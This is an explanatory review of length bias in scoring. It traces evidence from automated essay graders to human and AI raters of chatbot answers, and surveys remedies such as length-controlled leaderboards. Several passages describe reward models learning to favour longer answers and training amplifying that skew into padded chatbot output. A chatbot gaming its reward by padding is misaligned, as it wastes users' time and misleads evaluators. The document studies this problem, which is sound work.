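Bridgeman (2012), writing on behalf of ETS in *Why Bother with Research When We Have Common Sense?*, answered critics of automated scoring. He conceded that e-rater can't evaluate the logic of an argument and could give a high score to an illogical essay with good grammar and sophisticated vocabulary. But he argued that such essays are rare, because people who write well in the ways a computer can measure usually reason well too. The software also always gives the same essay the same score.

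Bridgeman's best evidence came from people who took the TOEFL twice, writing two essays each time. Scores from one human reader and e-rater on the first pair of essays predicted human scores on the second pair better than scores from two human readers did. He concluded that people and computers have different strengths and work best together.

This is not strong evidence, because the later scores also came from human readers of timed essays, who may have rewarded length too. If they did, software that rewards length can predict their scores well even if longer essays don't deserve the extra credit.

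Writing done outside the test is a better check. In an earlier study that Wendler and Bridgeman summarise, about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays and submitted two papers from their undergraduate courses. Trained readers marked the papers. The table shows how well different ways of scoring the GRE essays predicted those marks.

| Scores on the GRE essays | Correlation with marks for course papers |
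|---|---|
| E-rater alone | .24 |
| One human reader | .31 |
| One human reader and e-rater | .33 |
| Two human readers | .38 |
| Two human readers and e-rater | .36 |

Here two human readers did better than one reader and e-rater, and adding e-rater to two readers didn't help. The advantage Bridgeman reports may therefore hold only for predicting scores on other timed essays. The comparison isn't conclusive, because this study used an older version of e-rater and a different test. Scores from the two methods also correlated almost equally with the grades the students' own professors gave the papers (.16 for two readers and .15 for one reader and e-rater).

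### Neural networks without a length feature

Newer systems use neural networks, which don't need a list of features from their designers. A network converts the words of an essay into numbers and adjusts millions of internal weights until its output matches the human scores. Designers can no longer exclude length by leaving out word count, because the network can pick up length from the text itself.

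Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, tested how useful length is to such a network. They used ASAP, a standard collection of American school essays in which length and score correlate at .70 on average. Their simple network produced a set of numbers for each word and averaged them over the essay, which hides much of the information about length. They then divided the sum of these numbers by the average length of all essays on the topic instead of the essay's own length, so shorter essays got smaller results.

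This change raised agreement with human scores from .736 to .766, where 1 is perfect, about the same as the .764 that more elaborate networks had achieved. It didn't help on TOEFL essays, where length and score correlate less strongly (.59). Jeon and Strube suggest that length may also explain some of the elaborate networks' success.

The results for individual topics make this less convincing. About 70% of the total gain came from one of the eight topics, where the link between length and scores was unusually weak. The change also made almost no difference with a larger network that had already been trained on other texts.

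### Padding tests on language models

The effect of padding is much easier to test on software than on human readers, because a researcher can add empty words to an answer, have the program score it again, and attribute any change to the added words. Ravindran and Choi (2025) duplicated the text of each essay, which raised a neural network's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

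In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) ran the same test on a system that scores short answers about how to handle situations at work or in a group project, such as a disagreement over a schedule. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, check each answer for signs of skills such as collaboration, and a regression weights these signs to predict human ratings from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan added different kinds of text to 545 real answers.

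| Text added | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A statement of the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| A description of the situation in the question | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock promise to be respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 |

Describing the situation again made answers 77% longer without changing their scores, and repeating the whole answer lowered scores. Only the stock promise raised scores, perhaps because it gives relevant information about how the student would behave.

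Walsh and Ivan also paired answers with the wrong questions. The average score fell to 1.69 when the wrong question tested a different skill from the original, and to 2.38 when it tested the same one. The system penalised irrelevant answers but didn't reliably reject them. Even when the question tested a different skill, only 35% of the answers got the lowest score.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. The answers were much shorter than a typical essay, and the test was not meant to measure writing ability. A language model that grades essays on how well they develop their ideas might be more likely to raise a score because of extra text.

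The design helps explain why padding failed. The regression counts only the signs that the language models find, and empty words don't add signs of collaboration. But the weights come from human ratings. If the raters preferred longer answers, the regression could give too much weight to the signs that are most common in longer answers. A padding test wouldn't detect this, because padding adds words without adding those signs.

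## Does the essay record predict how people label chatbot answers?

If people who rate chatbots share the habits of essay readers, they should choose a padded answer over an equally good plain one more than half the time, and favour length most when asked about completeness. Length should be a weaker sign of quality than it is in a timed essay, because a chatbot can write more with almost no effort. Untrained raters may not share trained raters' preference for length, but where that preference exists, separate rating scales are unlikely to be enough to remove it. Only human votes and ratings can test these predictions, because AI judges have their own length preferences.

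### A padded answer beside a plain one

In the NeurIPS trial, a padded review had a 64% chance of outscoring its original, counting ties as half. But each judge saw only one version. A crowdworker who sees both may notice that the longer one adds nothing.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with chatbot answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. A language model answered each question, rewrote its answer to be longer without changing anything else, and then rewrote the long version to be shorter. Three crowdworkers compared the two rewrites of each answer and could call a tie.

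The majority chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, which fits 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear winner. With the margin of error, the rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 44%. Counting each of the other 11 pairs as half a win for the longer version gives about 36%, far below the 64% at NeurIPS. The labels were noisy, since the published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six. But noise moves a result towards 50%, so it can't explain a preference for shorter answers.

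The prediction therefore fails in its simplest form. This may be because raters saw the versions side by side, but the experiment also differed from the NeurIPS trial in other ways. Raters had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them read more carefully. The rewriting could also make the prose worse in ways a reader could dislike regardless of length. In the researchers' example, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grew to 41 words, and "strengthens muscles" became "muscular fortification through resistance training".

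A better test would show the same padded answers to some raters one at a time and to others in pairs. Nobody appears to have done this with chatbot answers.

### When raters judge completeness

People respond differently when the longer answer contains more information. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 words and again in about 50. Some answers were correct, and others had deliberate factual or language errors. The researchers checked and edited the answers by hand. Then 377 crowdworkers judged 5,280 pairs, and 20 people the researchers call experts, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200.

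Wu and Aji converted the choices into chess-style Elo ratings. If one kind of answer is rated *d* points above another, its expected chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). In a second round, raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The table gives the chance that a 100-word answer beats a 50-word answer of the same kind, calculated from the average rating gap across the three kinds without factual errors.

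| What raters judged | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 65% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 71% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 80% |
| Language | 55% | 65% |

The experts' ratings fit the prediction, since length mattered most for helpfulness, which included the depth of the answer. But their figures are rough, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. The crowdworkers' ratings don't fit the prediction, because length affected accuracy and helpfulness about equally.

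It is fair to rate the longer answers as somewhat more helpful, because 100 words can hold more advice than 50. Length's effect on the accuracy ratings is harder to justify, since neither the long nor the short answers in this table had factual errors. A halo effect could explain it.

Research on summaries gives similar evidence about completeness. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired and trained people to compare summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train language models to write summaries. The resulting summaries were longer than human-written ones, and people preferred those from the largest model to the human-written ones. Adjusting for length lowered this preference by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Raters also scored summaries on separate scales,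 and the model trained with human feedback had its largest advantage over models trained without it in coverage of the important information.

On news articles, the same raters scored the first three sentences of an article 6.23 out of 7 on average, and a human-written summary 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and Stiennon and colleagues attribute part of the gap to higher marks for coverage. A longer summary can cover more, so these results don't isolate a length bias. The NeurIPS trial is better evidence that completeness ratings are especially vulnerable to length, because Goldberg and colleagues added words without adding information.

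### Length without effort

Writing 400 words in 25 minutes is some evidence of a student's fluency, but a chatbot shows very little by writing 400 words, and many of them may be unnecessary. For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two researchers marked up 500 answers from ten language models and classed about 18% of the content as irrelevant and another 5% as only keeping the conversation going. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) gives restating the question and adding generic warnings as typical examples of such filler.

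Even so, longer answers can win votes about as reliably as longer essays get higher marks. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

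To compare this with essays, we can convert a correlation into the chance that the longer of two texts has the higher score. If lengths and scores follow bell curves, that chance is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the angle in radians. The SAT's correlation of .62 gives 71%, almost the same as the chatbot votes.

However, this experiment included some badly trained chatbots, one with a median answer of only 61 tokens (words or word fragments), so short answers often came from weak systems. To allow for this, researchers estimate each chatbot's general strength and the effect of length together, usually along with the effects of formatting such as lists and bold text. The table gives the chance that the longer answer wins when the two chatbots are equally strong, the other measured features match, and the answers differ in length by one standard deviation.

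| Votes | Chance that the longer answer wins | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 56% | Not reported here |
| RSI Arena, first round | 54% | 49% to 59% |
| RSI Arena, second round | 60% | 56% to 64% |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | 52% | 51% to 53% |

The last row comes from Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), *What Wins a Vote?*. They analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison website run by the French government. This row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because they measured length differences differently and also adjusted for vocabulary and sentence structure.

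These effects are much smaller than those in essays. Among TOEFL students of equal English proficiency, length explained about 39% of the remaining variation in scores, which again gives the longer essay about a 71% chance of the higher mark. Part of the difference is noise, since one stranger's vote is less consistent than the average of two trained raters' marks. But the results broadly support the prediction that length is a weaker sign of quality in chatbot answers than in essays.

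As in Volokh's law exam, the benefit of length levels off. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the French votes by answer length, the figure was 59% among shorter answers and 52% among longer ones.

The second round of RSI Arena shows how easily a chatbot's length can change. Each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. One chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and it nearly caught up with a reference model trained by NVIDIA, even after adjustment for length and formatting. The strongest chatbot cut its median from 519 tokens to 305 and kept its rank. Another gained almost 100 rating points with answers of about the same length as before. These changes weren't controlled experiments, because the agents altered much else during training.

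### Do untrained raters like length less?

In the German experiment, trainee teachers gave long essays lower marks than short ones, although professional raters had scored them equally. If scoring experience makes people prefer longer texts, crowdworkers might not share that preference.

Many people who label chatbot answers seem to favour longer ones. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which used language models to imitate human raters, checked its results with 13 crowdworkers and noted that they seemed to prefer longer outputs. The visitors to RSI Arena weren't trained raters either. But crowdworkers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues rejected stretched answers, so the content of the extra words may matter more than who reads them.

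Wu and Aji's experts favoured longer answers more strongly than their crowdworkers did, which seems to support the prediction. But the crowdworkers distinguished less sharply between good and bad answers of every kind. It's more informative to compare the cost of a short answer with the cost of a wrong one:

| Change to a correct 100-word answer | Rating points lost, crowdworkers | Rating points lost, experts |
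|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 |

Crowdworkers penalised answers nearly twice as much for being short as for containing serious errors, while experts penalised serious errors more. One answer with major errors suggested relieving stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and by trying an invented practice that combined yoga with playing the flute. Such mistakes should be easy to catch without special knowledge, so many crowdworkers were probably reading quickly.

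Relative to accuracy, the less expert group gave length more weight than the experts did. But Wu and Aji's experts had more education but no training in a scoring standard, and nobody appears to have tested chatbot raters before and after that kind of training.

### Do separate scales remove the effect?

Giving TOEFL essays six separate marks instead of one hardly weakened the link between marks and length. In Wu and Aji's second round, longer answers still had an advantage on all three scales, even language. Among crowdworkers, that advantage was smaller than in the overall ratings, but their ratings of different kinds of answer also moved closer together, so their judgments may just have become noisier.

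Crowdworkers didn't check facts even when they had a separate scale for accuracy. They rated short answers with several major errors at 955 for accuracy and short correct answers at 963. In a section headed "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", Wu and Aji report that separate scales improved GPT-4's judgments but not the crowdworkers'.

Another approach is to ask raters about length directly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large collection of preference labels, has guidelines for scoring an answer from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose), relative to what the question calls for. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct and a "yes" with an explanation is verbose. This is more sensible than counting words, but the guidelines class an answer as verbose whether the extra length is repetition or useful detail, so the score alone doesn't show whether an answer is padded.

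### How a slight preference becomes a long-winded chatbot

A small length bias in preference labels can have a large effect, because developers train chatbots to maximize reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews the evidence. Singhal and colleagues found that raters chose the longer answer disproportionately often, which lets a reward model treat length as a sign of quality. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that training greatly amplifies a slight skew in the labels.

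The training method that Stiennon and colleagues used helps explain why. It maximises

reward − *β* × log(new probability / original probability)

The second term penalises the new model for making an answer much more likely than the original model did, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that answer lengths follow a bell curve and that the reward model adds *b* for each standard deviation of length. If nothing else in the reward depends on length, the reward minus the penalty is highest when the average length rises by *b*/*β* standard deviations.

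If people choose the longer of two answers 55% of the time when the lengths differ by one standard deviation, *b* is about 0.2. With *β* at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their largest final model, the average length would rise by four standard deviations. Real training may stop well before this point, and the reward may not rise evenly with length. But a 55% preference, which would be hard to notice in a few hundred votes, could still make a chatbot's answers much longer.

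Reward models can also learn a preference that the raters don't have. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on the lengthened and shortened answers. The models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. Different people labelled the training data and judged the new pairs, but length had about the same relation to choices in both groups, so the models didn't simply copy an overall preference for length. They may have learned that longer answers win in certain situations and then applied that pattern too widely.

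Newer reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models ranked a correct solution to a school maths problem above an incorrect one. An older model did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 49.5% when it was concise, no better than guessing. Four other models did better with concise solutions (75% to 85%) than with verbose ones (56% to 71%).

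### AI judges are a separate matter

Developers often use language models to compare answers because they cost less than human raters, but the models' preferences are not evidence about how people rate. In Wu and Aji's overall ratings, for example, GPT-4 favoured longer answers much more strongly than either group of people did.

AI judges also differ from each other. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on answers expanded with filler, using a scale where positive scores mean a preference for the longer answer. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes the influence of length mainly to how much information an answer contains, as distinct from qualities such as correctness. This resembles the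 "appropriate heuristic" view of essay grading, but it concerns AI judges rather than people.

### Where the analogy with essays breaks down

An essay reader compares each essay with a remembered standard, while a chatbot rater usually has a second answer on the screen. The rater can use the second answer to notice repetition in the first and to see what the first left out.

The rater may also be the person who needs the answer. Visitors to RSI Arena could ask their own questions, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard based on comparisons that people make during their ordinary chats. Unnecessary text wastes these users' own time, which should make them less tolerant of padding than a paid grader. But a small study of health questions, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), suggests that this doesn't always happen. Participants who received long answers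 tended to scan them for relevant information, yet when asked, they tended to say they valued the length and thoroughness.

Factual accuracy matters more for chatbot answers than for essays. SAT readers were told to overlook wrong dates, but a wrong dose or legal deadline can make an otherwise good chatbot answer harmful. A longer answer has more room for mistakes, and raters have to check more claims. Raters who don't check them see the benefit of the extra detail but miss any errors in it.

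Pay and time also vary more than in a supervised scoring session. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 for a task of about four minutes and required a written reason. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait at least 20 seconds before responding, but two 100-word answers take 50 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Huang and colleagues discarded 23% of the votes in their first round, including votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. According to the theory about mental shortcuts, hurried raters should rely more on length, but none of these studies randomly assigned different reading times.

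Formatting also complicates the comparison, because chatbot answers, especially long ones, often have bulleted lists or bold text, which are rare in handwritten essays. In the French votes, bold text had a slightly stronger link with winning than length did. Some of the apparent preference for long answers may therefore be a preference for answers that are easy to scan.

### How well have the remedies worked?

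One promising result suggests that instructions to raters can reduce length bias. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) told raters to imagine that each summary had a word budget equal to its actual length, and to choose the one that used its budget better, so a 200-token summary had to achieve more than a 100-token one. Length had no significant effect on judged quality, although it had clearly affected judgments of the earlier Reddit summaries. The books project also capped summary lengths and used different texts, so the instruction may not fully explain the difference. The instruction also suits summaries better than chatbot answers, because a user who asks a simple question may not want a 500-word reply, however well it uses its budget.

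General advice to value conciseness seems weaker. Stiennon and colleagues listed conciseness among six qualities of a good summary but told raters to give it less weight than most of the others. They also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, but length still influenced the results.

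Matching answers by length removes length as a cue from each comparison. Stiennon and colleagues partly did this by using only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. But a reward model also needs to learn when a longer answer is better. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, balancing the lengths in the training data made rewards less dependent on length, but the reward model then predicted people's choices less accurately. Its failure rate more than doubled on questions where people wanted the longer answer.

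Training reward models with padded answers as bad examples is closer to how essay raters would be taught to recognise empty words. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened 1,000 answers that people had rejected and trained reward models to rank them below the chosen answers. The models then ranked the longer version higher in about 45% of test pairs, down from 60%; people preferred it in 34%. Their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But their disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The training therefore reduced the models' overall preference for longer answers without clearly improving their ability to distinguish useful length from padding.

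The most widely used remedy is to adjust the results for length after the answers have been rated. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does this for a test in which an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with a baseline's. A regression estimates how the difference in length affects the judge's choices, then predicts what the judge would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. This raised the rank correlation between the test's results and Chatbot Arena's human ratings from .94 to .98. Since the human ratings weren't adjusted for length, the improvement suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than people did. More recent work, such as *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), uses a similar adjustment to check that a new training method's advantage doesn't just come from longer answers.

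In August 2024, Chatbot Arena began offering a similar adjustment for human votes, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe. For answers of *a* and *b* tokens, they measure the difference in length as

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Answers of 40 and 20 tokens therefore differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 differ by only 0.02. The formula for predicting votes includes this number and similar ones for headings, lists and bold text. Length had the largest effect of the four. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The website, now called Arena, has shown adjusted rankings by default since May 2025.

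Li and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may remove some real quality along with the bias. A chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step may give answers that are longer and more often correct. They propose randomised trials to separate the bias from real quality.

On the French public leaderboard Compar:IA in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th on raw votes and first after adjustment, while Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjusted rankings agreed better with independent tests of ability. Across 38 models scored on a broad capability index, the rank correlation between the index and the leaderboard was .72 with no adjustment, .70 after adjustment for formatting, and .64 after adjustment for length and language as well. They found no good evidence that adjustment made the rankings a better guide to capability, and recommended publishing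 both versions.

An adjusted ranking can also differ from what people choose. In the second round of RSI Arena, NVIDIA's reference model and the strongest agent-trained chatbot were level after adjustment. But in 65 direct comparisons near the end, people chose NVIDIA's answer 39 times and the other chatbot's 18 times. The raw votes are more useful to a developer who wants to know which chatbot people currently prefer. The adjusted ratings estimate which one people would prefer if both wrote in the same style, and this estimate depends on the assumption that style can change while the content stays the same.
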